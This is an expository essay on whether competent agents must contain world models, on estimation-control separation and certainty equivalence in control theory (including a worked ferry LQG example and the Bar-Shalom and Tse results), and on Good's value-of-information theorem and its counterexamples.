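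Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked quite well. But the agents planned with explicit models learned from that exploration, though the procedure didn't access those models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that choices can reveal a model, but it doesn't show that an agent built without one would acquire one.

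### Randomness, hidden states and partial competence

The original proof assumed that the agent always acts in the same way in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that a model can also be recovered from an agent that randomises, provided δ is below 0.5. A robot that flips a coin between the flags can achieve δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the chair, because it succeeds half the time and no robot can do better than succeed every time. The error bound is wider for randomising agents: for fifty drops, a 0.1 chance of collapse and δ = 0.2, it is about 0.093, twice the earlier figure.

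A real agent may be very good at most goals and hopeless at a few. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) therefore replaced the limit on every failure with a limit on the average. The argument starts from how much a wrong choice lowers the chance of success. If one flag would succeed 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that falls 5% short of the best possible success rate can raise the wrong flag at most one time in fifteen. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it could raise the wrong flag every time and fall less than 4% short. We can therefore infer a lot about the agent's predictions from low average regret when the two chances are far apart, but very little when they are close.

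Nayebi also covers agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. Their choices may not reveal the hidden workings of the world, because different workings can produce the same observations. But two histories may call for clearly different predictions about what the agent will observe if it takes certain actions. To bet well on those predictions, the agent must remember something that distinguishes the histories. It need not remember differences that don't affect its bets, and in general an agent may keep only what its tasks need.

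These results also don't give the agent or the observer every kind of causal knowledge. Suppose a chair breaks half the time when someone sits down heavily, and half the time when someone sits down gently. The same half of the chairs might break either way, or half might break only under heavy sitting and the other half only under gentle sitting. Both possibilities give the same probabilities for each action, so someone who breaks a chair by sitting heavily cannot learn from the probabilities whether sitting gently would have helped. Nayebi shows that this limit holds even when the observer recovers the probabilities exactly.

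Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption of general competence. They prove that for a non-optimal agent that reacts only to its goal and the present state, no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth. For example, a robot might be 1% worse than the best possible one at a certain step. If the goal requires 300 successful repetitions of that step, the robot's chance of success is about 5% of the best robot's. The guarantee at 1,601 steps for a very unreliable robot is correct, but few unreliable robots would meet its conditions.

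Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. When the agent does very well at these goals, the bound is much tighter: about 0.011, compared with 0.043 from the original theorem, for fifty repetitions, a true probability of 0.1 and a failure rate of 0.01. They prove that, for transitions that don't pass, no method of constructing a model from the agent's behaviour can avoid substantial error. An agent could know about the chairs but not the windows. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it is better suited to checking an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment than to learning about an unfamiliar one.

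Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered an agent whose single aim is to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward depends on the state. Someone who knows nothing about the environment, and then learns which policy is optimal, gains exactly S log₂ A bits of information about the environment, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Describing the environment fully takes 1,900 separate probabilities, and a computer normally uses 64 bits to store just one of them.

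The reason is that an optimal policy for one reward is only a list of the best action in each state. There are 5²⁰ possible lists, all equally likely to be the best at first, and learning which one is best rules out the rest. For the habitual sitter, who has one situation and two options, the list contains one bit of information. Harwood and colleagues also regard the goals in the original theorem as unnatural, since succeeding at them amounts to knowing the probabilities. This is a fair criticism of how much the theorem explains, because an agent that can answer enough disguised questions about probabilities must, in some sense, have the answers. The theorem is still valuable because it shows that such questions can be posed as goals and bounds how wrong the answers can be.

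### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's policy encodes a world model. They explicitly leave open whether the agent uses a world model to plan its choices.

Suppose an engineer works out the right flag for each of the goals about ten drops, prints the answers in a small book and deletes the model used to calculate them. A robot that looks up its answers in the book acts just like one that calculates them, and an observer could recover the 0.3 from either robot's choices. But the robot with the book never predicts a collapse or compares outcomes.

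The book would be impossibly large if it had to cover every possible goal. Ten drops can produce 1,024 different patterns of collapses, and a goal could accept any set of these patterns, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals, or more than 10³⁰⁸. This is a good reason to expect that a very general agent of limited size calculates its answers somehow, and a model is a compact way to do it. But the theorem sets no limit on the agent's size, and its proof needs only about as many goals as there are drops, few enough for the answers to fit on one page.

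Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem comes closer to showing that a model must be in use. It applies well to the carpenter's slip of paper if the carpenter has left before a sitter arrives and the sitter has no other evidence. Suppose the slip must let every sitter choose optimally, however bad a fall would be for them, while carrying as little information as possible. Suppose also that any difference in the probability of a break would change the best choice for some possible sitter. Then the slip must distinguish exactly those inspections that lead to different probabilities, so its contents are equivalent to the carpenter's updated probabilities, whatever code the carpenter uses.

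Here the later choice depends on a stored model, because the model is the only information about the chair left when the sitter arrives. But this holds only under strict conditions. If the sitter can inspect the chair again, as Brooks would advise, or if the carpenter has plenty of paper and writes down every creak, the slip may take some other form.

Researchers have to look inside an AI system to find out whether it uses a model. They look for patterns of activity in a neural network that correspond to states of the world, such as the position of pieces on a game board. They then alter a pattern and check whether the system acts as if the piece had moved. This test can distinguish the robot with the book from the one that calculates, which observing their choices could not do. An agent may also have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that observing its choices would not reveal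 the model.

Richens and colleagues describe one way to recover what the agent expects, even if those expectations are wrong. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which is what a skeptic would want proved.

They nevertheless conclude in their discussion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In machine learning, a model-free method trains an agent to act without a separate component for predicting what will happen. The theorem doesn't rule out such methods, but it implies that the policy of any agent they produce with the required competence must contain information about the environment, perhaps without any identifiable part of the agent being its model.

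### Where the encoded model comes from

The proof uses only the first action the agent takes when given each goal, so it applies whether the agent learned from its own experience, evolved, or copied the book from someone else. It therefore only partly supports Tailcalled's claim that a working consequentialist must either know everything or be able to learn. The knowledge has to come from somewhere, but the agent need not have done the learning, and the learning need not have been chosen for its consequences.

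The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent would revise its model, since the probabilities in its environment never change. Suppose the workshop switches to a weaker glue and the chance of a collapse rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A robot that calculates from a separate model can change one number and then raise the right flag for every goal. A robot with a book needs a revised book. The two robots had the same policy and encoded the same model before the change, but the one with the separate model is much easier to correct.

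*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of upkeep by studying agents that have to discover which environment they are in. For example, two buildings might have identical doorways, but the agent should turn left at the doorway in one and right in the other. An agent that does well in both must arrive at the doorway with something in its memory that differs between the buildings. If a wrong turn lowers the agent's score by 10, and the agent always reaches the doorway and scores within 1 of the best possible in each building, then the probability distributions of its memories at the doorway must differ between the buildings by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

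To choose competently, such an agent has to collect evidence and remember it until it is needed. The result does not establish how the agent does this. It could start with a probability for each building and apply Bayes' rule to everything it sees on the way to the doorway. If the carpets are different colours, it could just remember the colour of the carpet.

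## When estimating and acting can be separated without loss

An agent that reaches the doorway with a probability for each building can safely forget the carpets if those probabilities already reflect everything it saw on the way and only the building matters. Control engineers have proved results of this kind for machines that must steer while still working out where they are, giving conditions under which computational separation holds.

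### Three properties

The word "separation" covers at least three properties, which are easiest to see with a chair.

To choose between plans, an agent may need only its posterior (its probabilities after updating) from past data. This holds very widely, because if an agent trusts its model and remembers its data, the past affects the prospects of any plan only through the probabilities the agent gives to the present state of the world. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls a sufficient summary of the past an information state, and the posterior is one.

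Certainty equivalence is a much stronger condition. It holds if the agent can treat the average of its posterior as a known fact and still choose the best action. Suppose a carpenter's posterior for the load that would break a chair is a bell curve with an average of 100 kg and a standard deviation of 20 kg. A sitter who weighs 80 kg and treats the 100 kg as a fact will sit. But the chance of a break is about 16%, well above the ordinary sitter's threshold of 1/11, and sitting is worth about −7.5. With a standard deviation of 10 kg, the chance falls to 2.3% and sitting is worth about 7.5. The right choice changes even though the average stays the same, so the carpenter has to report more than the average.

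The third property is the absence of a dual effect. An action has a dual effect if it changes both the world and how uncertain the agent will be later. Sitting on a chair has a dual effect because it also shows whether the chair will hold. Taking an umbrella doesn't, because it doesn't change how well anyone can forecast tomorrow's rain.

Writers use the word "separation" for different members of this family. Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, applies it to problems with no dual effect, in which one can work out the posterior first and then the best action. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, apply it where the best action depends on the data only through the posterior average.

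### A ferry on a straight line

All three properties hold in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, or LQG. Imagine a pilot who has to keep a ferry on a straight line across a bay. Let *x* be the ferry's distance from the line in metres, *u* the pilot's correction, and *y* the position shown by a satellite receiver. Each minute,

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

Here *w* is the push from wind and waves, and *v* is the receiver's error. Both are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve) with an average of zero, and each is independent from one minute to the next. The pilot wants to minimise the long-run average of q·x² + r·u², where *q* is the weight given to being off the line and *r* is the weight given to steering. The general problem has the same form, with lists of numbers in place of *x*, *u* and *y*, and matrices in place of *a* and *b*.

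Let *a*, *b* and *q* be 1 and *r* be 2. The wind's push has variance 1, and the receiver's error has variance 6.

The standard estimator for this problem is the Kalman filter. It first predicts the new position, m = a·x̂ + b·u, from the last estimate x̂ and the last correction. It then moves part of the way from the prediction towards the receiver's reading:

new x̂ = m + g·(y − m), where g = S / (S + V)

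S is the variance of the prediction's error and V that of the receiver's. In this example S settles at 3, since each reading reduces the variance to 2 and the wind adds 1 before the next. So *g* is 3/(3 + 6), or one third. If the filter predicts 6 metres and the receiver shows 12, the estimate is 8.

The controller multiplies the estimate by a fixed number:

u = −k·x̂, where k = abP / (r + b²P)

P = q + a²P − (abP)² / (r + b²P)

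P is the total penalty for each squared metre of deviation, including all the later penalties it leads to. Here P is 2 and *k* is one half, so the pilot steers 4 metres back towards the line.

Now suppose fuel becomes more expensive, so that *r* rises to 12. P becomes 4, *k* falls to one quarter and the pilot steers back only 2 metres, but the estimate is still 8. If the pilot buys a better receiver instead, with an error variance of 2, *g* rises to one half and *k* doesn't change. One engineer could build the filter and another the controller without needing each other's numbers.

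The estimator can leave out the costs for two reasons. The pilot knows the correction, so it shifts the ferry and the prediction by the same amount and drops out of the error:

xₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁ = a·(xₜ − x̂ₜ) + wₜ

Steering doesn't change how uncertain the position will be afterwards, so there is no dual effect. The other reason is that the expected value of a square splits into two parts. If the pilot's estimate of x is x̂ and its error has variance S, the expected value of x² is x̂² + S. Steering can reduce x̂² but can't change S, so uncertainty adds the same amount however the pilot steers. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, write of a similar problem that the decision maker prefers less uncertainty but does not let the amount of it affect the decision.

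The costs have some influence on the estimator, because the average is the right estimate to report only when costs are quadratic. If there were rocks on one side of the line, the pilot would want to keep further from them when the receiver was poor, and would have to know the uncertainty S as well as the estimate x̂. The Gaussian assumption matters less. Derpich and Yüksel note that separation survives in linear-quadratic problems with non-Gaussian noise, although the posterior average is then no longer a simple weighted sum of the data.

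### Simon and Theil

Certainty equivalence came from economics. Herbert Simon published the theorem in 1956 for a planner with quadratic costs, and Henri Theil generalised it a year later. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil credits Simon with the result and describes it as separating the decision into two steps. The planner first maximises as if there were no uncertainty, then replaces the random quantities in the answer with their expected values. According to the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, Simon also coined the name, but Theil had a similar result in 1954.

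The exact theorem requires a quadratic payoff and linear relations between actions and results. *First Order Certainty Equivalence* (Malinvaud, 1969) proves an approximate version for functions that need only be differentiable. Roughly, this works because a smooth curve is close to quadratic over a small range, so a little uncertainty hardly changes the best action. The result doesn't apply to the sitter, whose payoff drops from 10 to −100 at a single point. The lecture notes give an example where acting on the average does badly. An uncertain quantity is nearly always −1 but on rare occasions enormous, and its average is exactly zero. Acting as if it were zero leads to nearly three times the loss of the best action.

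Van de Water and Willems (1981) pointed out in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* that replacing unknowns with their averages is ambiguous, because the result depends on how the unknowns are expressed. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 9, its average is 5. But the same system could be described by the square root of that quantity, which is 1 or 3. The average is then 2, which corresponds to 4 for the original quantity. Van de Water and Willems avoided this ambiguity by averaging actions instead. For each way the uncertain quantities might turn out, they considered the action one would take now if one knew them all, then averaged those actions given the observations. They proved that the LQG problem is certainty equivalent in this sense.

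### What the pilot already knows

The pilot doesn't know where the ferry is, but does know *a*, *b* and the variances of the wind and the receiver. Hansen and Sargent stress that the decision maker in Simon's and Theil's work likewise has no doubts about the model's specification. The Kalman filter only updates the estimate of the ferry's position. Someone else has already chosen the model's variables and worked out how the ferry responds to the rudder.

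Hansen and Sargent also considered a decision maker who suspects that the model is slightly wrong and wants to do tolerably well even if its errors are of the most harmful kind. Forecasting and optimising are still separate steps, and the optimising step is unchanged. But the forecasts now come from a deliberately pessimistic version of the model, and the forecaster must know the payoffs to work out which errors would do the most harm. The two engineers therefore can no longer work without each other's numbers.

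### Caution and probing

Suppose instead that the pilot is new to the ferry and doesn't know *b*, the effect of the rudder. The pilot's best guess is 0.5, with a variance of 0.5. For simplicity, assume the receiver is perfect. A steady current will carry the ferry 3.5 metres off the line unless the pilot steers against it. The penalty for steering is 0.2 times the square of the correction, and only one correction remains.

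A pilot who treats 0.5 as a fact will apply a correction of about 3.9 against the current. But the uncertainty about *b* now matters, because the error it causes grows with the correction. If *s* is the variance of *b*, the uncertain part of *b·u* has variance *s·u²*. Taking this into account puts *s* into the denominator of the best correction:

u = −b̂·(a·x + c) / (r + b̂² + s)

Here b̂ is the best guess for *b*, and *c* is the drift from the current. The best correction is only about 1.8, and control theorists call this restraint "caution".

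If more corrections will follow, there is also a reason to steer harder, because a large correction shows how the ferry responds, which helps with every later one. Başar traces the idea to A. A. Feldbaum, who recognised that control generally has two roles, moving the system towards its target and improving the information available later. Steering to gain information is called probing. By a general theorem, evidence that can be gathered without any sacrifice can't lower an ideal agent's expected utility, but a large correction does involve some sacrifice.

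Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured the conflict in a system with just two actions. The state started at zero and followed x′ = a·x + b·u + c + noise. The controller was given *a*, *c* and the exact state, but only a mean and variance for *b*. The total to minimize was half the sum of the squared states and the weighted squared actions. For each first action, Bar-Shalom and Tse drew *b* and the noise at random, updated the estimate of *b*, applied the best second action and recorded the total, then averaged over 10,000 runs. The second action was always the best available, so the methods differed only in the first.

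The table gives the size of the first action, followed by the average cost. The cautious method accounts for the current uncertainty about *b* but does not choose actions to reduce it.

| Case | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Best action found |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.53, cost 18.16 | 1.71, cost 17.24 | 1.63, cost 17.23 |
| II | 5.30, cost 17.18 | 2.69, cost 12.53 | 2.46, cost 12.50 |
| III | 5.30, cost 18.47 | 2.69, cost 14.55 | 2.85, cost 14.54 |
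| IV | 0, cost 24.10 | 0, cost 24.10 | 1.67, cost 17.60 |
| V | 1.51, cost 2.11 | 0.77, cost 1.89 | 0.89, cost 1.88 |
| VI | 1.25, cost 1.56 | 0.62, cost 1.41 | 0.70, cost 1.41 |
| VII | 0.34, cost 0.66 | 0.49, cost 0.63 | 0.85, cost 0.61 |

In Case IV the best guess for *b* is zero, so an action is as likely to make things worse as better. A controller that doesn't plan to learn therefore does nothing. The state drifts to about 3.5, which gives no information about *b*, so the controller does nothing again. Pushing by 1.67 instead adds about 1.0 to the loss in the first period, but it cuts the variance of *b* from 0.5 to about 0.06. The controller can then push in the right direction, which reduces the loss in the second period by about 7.5.

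Planning to learn helped very little in most of the other cases. The cautious method lost less than half a percent in five of them, and 4.6% in Case VII. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed this to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since an action taken for other reasons also reveals something about *b*. Ignoring the uncertainty altogether lost between 5% and 37% across the seven cases. They concluded that caution outweighed probing in every case but the fourth. By their own figures, Case VII seems to be another exception, because the best first action there is two and a half times the certainty-equivalent one. In that case the state after the first action wasn't penalized, so experimenting did little harm.

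Probing is also hard to do well. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method, which approximates the value of future information, came second in Case IV with a cost of 18.70. It did worse than the cautious method in all six other cases.

The posterior is still sufficient in Case IV, meaning the controller needs nothing else from the past, but the controller also has to work out what the posterior would become after each possible action. Tse distinguishes between feedback controllers, which use only past measurements, and closed-loop controllers, which also use the statistics of future measurements. In the LQG problem, the best closed-loop controller is a feedback controller, because no action can change how informative later measurements will be. Where actions can change this, the sitter needs the carpenter's slip of paper with today's probabilities and also needs to know what the carpenter would write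 after each possible test of the chair.

### A theorem from 1974 and its correction

In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse published an influential theorem relating certainty equivalence to the dual effect. It states that, for systems with linear dynamics and any kind of sensor, certainty equivalence holds for all quadratic costs if and only if there is no dual effect, meaning that past actions don't affect the variance of the agent's estimate.

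Nearly half a century later, Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in one direction of the proof. That direction assumes certainty equivalence and considers the part of the future cost that comes from uncertainty. Either this part doesn't depend on the present action, or it does and the certainty-equivalent action happens to minimise it. Bar-Shalom and Tse rejected the second possibility because they reasoned that the certainty-equivalent action changes with the penalty on control and the uncertainty part does not, so the action can't minimise that part at every penalty. But their argument fails when the best estimate of the state is zero, because the certainty-equivalent action is then zero at every penalty.

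Derpich and Yüksel turned this gap into a counterexample. Suppose the ferry's receiver shows nothing in the first minute and only which side of the line the ferry is on in the second. At the start the pilot has no reason to favour either side, so the certainty-equivalent action is to leave the rudder alone. Steering would affect what the pilot learns. If the pilot steers hard to the right, the receiver will almost certainly show "right", which tells the pilot almost nothing new. With *a* and *b* equal to 1, and a variance of 1 for both the starting position and the wind, the average squared error of the position estimate after the reading is about 0.73 if the pilot does nothing and 1.41 after a correction of 2 metres. There is therefore a dual effect, but the pilot can ignore it because doing nothing is also the most informative action.

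The other direction of the theorem still holds, and Derpich and Yüksel strengthened it. The 1974 definition is strict because it requires that no possible sequence of actions affects the uncertainty. They proved that certainty equivalence follows if the average squared error is the same for every policy in some set that includes the best policy and the certainty-equivalent one. For instance, a sensor may be perfect within a certain range and noisy outside it. Some policies could drive the system out of range, but the condition is still met if the policies in the set never do.

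A designer can sometimes remove a dual effect. In *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues studied networks in which the state of the system determines which measurements are sent, so the controller's actions influence which measurements it later receives. Removing past actions from the rule for sending measurements restored certainty equivalence.

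### Forgetting

Separation can fail when a controller doesn't retain its past observations, even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Başar reviews the best-known example, which Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. At the first stage, the controller observes the state exactly and may shift it, but incurs a penalty for doing so. At the second, it gets only a noisy reading of the shifted state, has no memory of the first stage, and must bring the state as close to zero as it can.

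Başar gives figures for a starting state with variance 10, noise with variance 1, and a weight of 0.1 on the squared shift. The best linear rule has a loss of 0.900. A rule that pulls positive states towards one value and negative states towards another has a loss of about 0.520. The two groups are far enough apart for the second stage to tell them apart from a noisy reading, so the first action partly serves to pass information to the second stage. If the controller could remember the first stage, this would be an ordinary LQG problem and the first action would not need to convey information.

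### Nearly optimal without planning to learn

Engineers rarely know a system's parameters exactly, so they often estimate them from data and then design the controller as if the estimates were correct. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that for linear systems with quadratic costs, the extra cost grows only with the square of the estimation error, as long as the error is small enough.

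The ferry shows why. With the original prices and a perfect receiver, the running cost rises by about 0.3% if the pilot thinks the rudder is 20% more effective than it is. If the pilot thinks it is 40% more effective, the cost rises by about 1.1%, roughly four times as much. Costs are nearly flat around the best value of *k*, so a small mistake in *k* does little harm. Estimation errors usually shrink as one over the square root of the number of observations, so the extra cost shrinks as one over the number of observations.

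The error does have to be small, however. If steering took almost no effort, the pilot would try to cancel the whole deviation every minute. A pilot who thought the rudder was less than half as effective as it is would then overshoot by more than the original deviation, and the ferry would swing further out each time. Mania and colleagues compared their result with an earlier method that explicitly guards against errors in the model. That method's bound on lost performance is proportional to the error rather than to its square, but it holds for larger errors. They concluded that allowing for model error is important when uncertainty is moderate.

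These results concern a controller designed once, from data already collected. A pilot who has to learn while steering faces a further difficulty, because the way the pilot steers can make it impossible to estimate *a* and *b*. Suppose the pilot always steers back by half the deviation. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the ferry's deviation halves each minute, apart from the wind. If *a* is 1.1 and *b* is 1.2, the deviation also halves, since 1.1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. No amount of data from this pilot could distinguish the two ferries, although the best correction on the second is about 54% of the deviation.

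Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, used this ambiguity to prove that regret must grow at least as fast as the square root of T, the number of steps. Regret here is the total cost over those steps minus what the total would have been under the best controller for the true system. The bound holds because a controller that stays too close to the best policy for one system produces data that cannot distinguish that system from a slightly different one. Other researchers had conjectured that regret could grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

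They also proved that a simple method achieves this rate. The controller acts on its current estimates, adds a little random noise to each action, and re-estimates the system at intervals that double each time. Over T steps, noise with variance σ² adds about T·σ² to the total loss, and the remaining errors in the estimates add about 1/σ². The sum is lowest when σ² is 1/√T, which makes each part about √T. For 10,000 steps, that is a variance of about 0.01, ignoring constants that depend on the system. Random noise would also have solved the problem in Case IV, where the controller did nothing because its estimates gave no reason to push either way.

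So in linear systems, an engineer can plan the experiments just by setting a schedule for the noise in advance. The engineer still needs to start with a controller that keeps the system stable. Simchowitz and Foster also warn that in other kinds of problem, adding random noise to the apparently best action can be a very poor way to learn. In some, the time needed to learn grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent has to plan ahead.

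### Which conditions buy what

If an agent has reason to trust its model and remembers the data, the posterior is sufficient for choosing its actions. This is the most general kind of separation, and it holds even when costs aren't quadratic and actions affect later estimation errors. If the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, the agent can replace the posterior with its mean, provided that actions don't affect later estimation errors or that the certainty-equivalent action is already the best one for keeping those errors small. When no available action changes what the agent will learn, it also has no reason to plan experiments.

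An agent that doesn't know a parameter can treat it as another hidden part of the state, as Bar-Shalom and Tse did with *b*. The posterior then covers the parameter too and is again sufficient. But *b·u* is now the product of an unknown quantity and a chosen one, so the enlarged system is no longer linear, and the agent has to consider how its actions will affect what it learns. The posterior may also be too large to use. For the ferry with known parameters, an estimate and a variance describe it completely. Tse points out that in general, describing it may take infinitely many numbers or a list that grows with every observation, and that computing and storing the best action for each possible posterior is practically impossible. Most real controllers therefore use a summary of the posterior, which requires someone to choose what to leave out.

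## Gathering evidence and thinking as choices

A pilot who steers hard to learn how the ferry responds accepts a worse position now in return for better corrections later. Someone who presses on a chair before sitting down makes a similar trade. In each case, one of the options would improve the agent's world model, and the agent can compare it with the others by expected outcome. So an agent that only chooses by consequences will still do some of the work of maintaining its world model, and how much it does depends on how useful the evidence is to it.

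### What a test is worth

The ordinary sitter gets a utility of 10 if the chair holds, −100 if it breaks and 0 for standing. With a 0.05 chance of a break, sitting has an expected utility of 4.5. If a perfect test could show whether the chair is going to break, the sitter would sit in the 95% of cases where it holds and stand in the rest, for an expected utility of 9.5. The value of information is the rise in expected utility from being able to observe something before acting, so the test is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5.0.

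An easier test sounds an alarm for 80% of the chairs that would break and for none that would hold. The table shows what each test result contributes to the expected utility of sitting and standing, weighted by its probability.

| Result | Chance | Sit | Stand | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.04 | −4.0 | 0 | Stand |
| No alarm | 0.96 | 8.5 | 0 | Sit |
| Total | 1.00 | 4.5 | 0 | |

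Without the test, the sitter has to pick one column, and the best column totals 4.5. With the test, the sitter can pick the better entry in each row, for a total of 8.5, so the test is worth 4.0. Pressing on the seat and listening for a creak is worth only 1.8 on the earlier figures, because some sturdy chairs creak too.

The person with the bad hip values a fall at −1,000. For them, the perfect test is worth 9.5, but the imperfect one is worth nothing because they would stand whatever the result. Even a chair that passes it has a 1.04% chance of breaking, which is above their 0.99% threshold for sitting. A carpenter can estimate the risk without knowing who will sit in the chair, but needs to know that to judge whether a test is worth running.

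### Good's theorem

None of these values is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, then a horse's chance of winning given a little evidence is just as correct as its chance given a lot, so Ayer asked why we should bet on the second. Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, Frank Ramsey had left a version in an unpublished note, and Savage had included a proof in his 1954 book.

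The proof needs several assumptions, most of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out explicitly:

- The evidence costs nothing, and neither collecting it nor having it changes the world or the value of any act.
- The agent's decision to look, and its later choice of an act, tell it nothing about the state of the world.
- The agent has a single probability for each state, and these probabilities obey the usual laws.
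- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.
- The agent ranks options by expected utility.

Let *s* be a state of the world, *a* an act and *e* a possible result of the test. Define

g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s) · U(a, s)

The table's entry for act *a* and result *e* is g(a, e). An agent that chooses now must use the same act for every result, so it gets the best column total, maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). An agent that looks first can use a different act for each result. After seeing *e*, act *a* has an expected utility of g(a, e)/P(e). Multiplying this by P(e), the chance of getting that result, gives g(a, e), so looking first has an expected utility of Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e).

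Now take the act that is best without looking. It is still available after every result, so in each row the best entry is at least as high as the entry for that act. Adding up the rows gives

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

which is the theorem. The two sides are equal only if a single act is among the best for every result that could occur, as standing is for the person with the bad hip.

Ayer had asked about evidence that a person already has, while Good's theorem is about evidence that a person could collect. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the same proof supports consulting them if it takes no effort. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, considers the theorem a lesser achievement than the definition behind it. Under that definition, the practical value of a set of probabilities is the utility of the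 option it leads the agent to pick. This treats beliefs as tools, although the agent still revises them by Bayes' rule.

### The present model sets the price

The agent has to calculate the value of a test before running it, so it uses the model it already has. If the ordinary sitter puts the chance of a break at *p*, a perfect test is worth 100*p* when *p* is below 1/11 and 10(1 − *p*) when it is above. A sitter who puts that chance at 0.0005 would therefore give up at most 0.05 to run the test.

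Someone who is certain that the chair is sound will not pay even a penny to test it. If the chair in fact breaks half the time, sitting on it is worth −45 on average, while sitting only after it passes a perfect test is worth 5, so the test they refuse would improve their prospects by 50.

Good's theorem therefore confirms tailcalled's claim that maximising expected utility gives an agent some incentive to reduce uncertainty. The commenter is right that an agent must rely on its existing model to decide where to look. But it can also receive evidence it didn't look for, and Bayes' rule will then correct a probability that was too low, unless that probability was zero.

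### When it is better not to know

The assumption that looking changes nothing is the easiest to break. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Knowing a result can also spoil an act. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography but can first find out who the villain is. Once the reader knows, the biography is the better choice, but the reader would have had more fun reading the novel without the information. One could save the theorem by saying that reading the novel with the ending known is a different act, so this evidence is not free in the required sense.

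Other cases involve somebody who has predicted the choice. Schwarz imagines a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and puts $1 in it. A friend who saw this hands you a note about which box has the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you ignore the note, you will get the dollar, because you will take the box the psychologist expected. If you read it, you will follow it and get an average of 90 cents. The proof assumes that your choice tells you nothing about the boxes, but here your uninformed choice is very good evidence of where the money is.

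The trouble is different for Jeffrey's decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news of doing it would be. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds $1,000,000 if a reliable tester predicted that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Followers of Jeffrey's original theory take only the opaque box, since doing so is good news about what is inside. Skyrms adds a free look into the opaque box before the choice. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and the tester would probably have foreseen this. They therefore refuse to look, because choosing to look would be news that the opaque box is probably empty.

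An agent may also doubt that it will use the evidence properly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that agents have good reasons for this doubt, and that rationality can then require them to turn down free and relevant evidence. Suppose the ordinary sitter might misremember which result of the cheaper test means danger. Reading the result correctly is worth 8.5. Reading it backwards means sitting after an alarm and standing otherwise, which is worth −4. If the chance of reading it backwards is above 32%, the sitter does better to skip the test and sit down.

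Some agents assign a range of probabilities to a state instead of a single one. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, and you may either take $4 or bet on heads, which pays $10 and so is worth $5 on average. You also have no firm opinion about whether a chair is cracked, and would accept any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The coin has nothing to do with the chair. Your friend now offers to tell you whether the coin and the chair "match", meaning heads and cracked or tails and sound. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the chair is cracked. If they don't, it becomes the probability that the chair is sound. Either could be as low as 0.1. If you are cautious and judge a bet by its worst acceptable probability, you will then take the $4 in either case, and would pay up to $1 beforehand not to be told.

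In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined when agents prefer ignorance, including agents with a range of probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) likewise shows that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing rules for choosing with them.

The last assumption is that the agent maximizes expected utility. Buchak (2010) argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that evidence can mislead someone into a worse act, and that the possible gains don't always make up for this risk. In Buchak's theory, an agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. This is ordinary expected utility if *r*(*x*) = *x*, but if *r*(*x*)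 = *x*², the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

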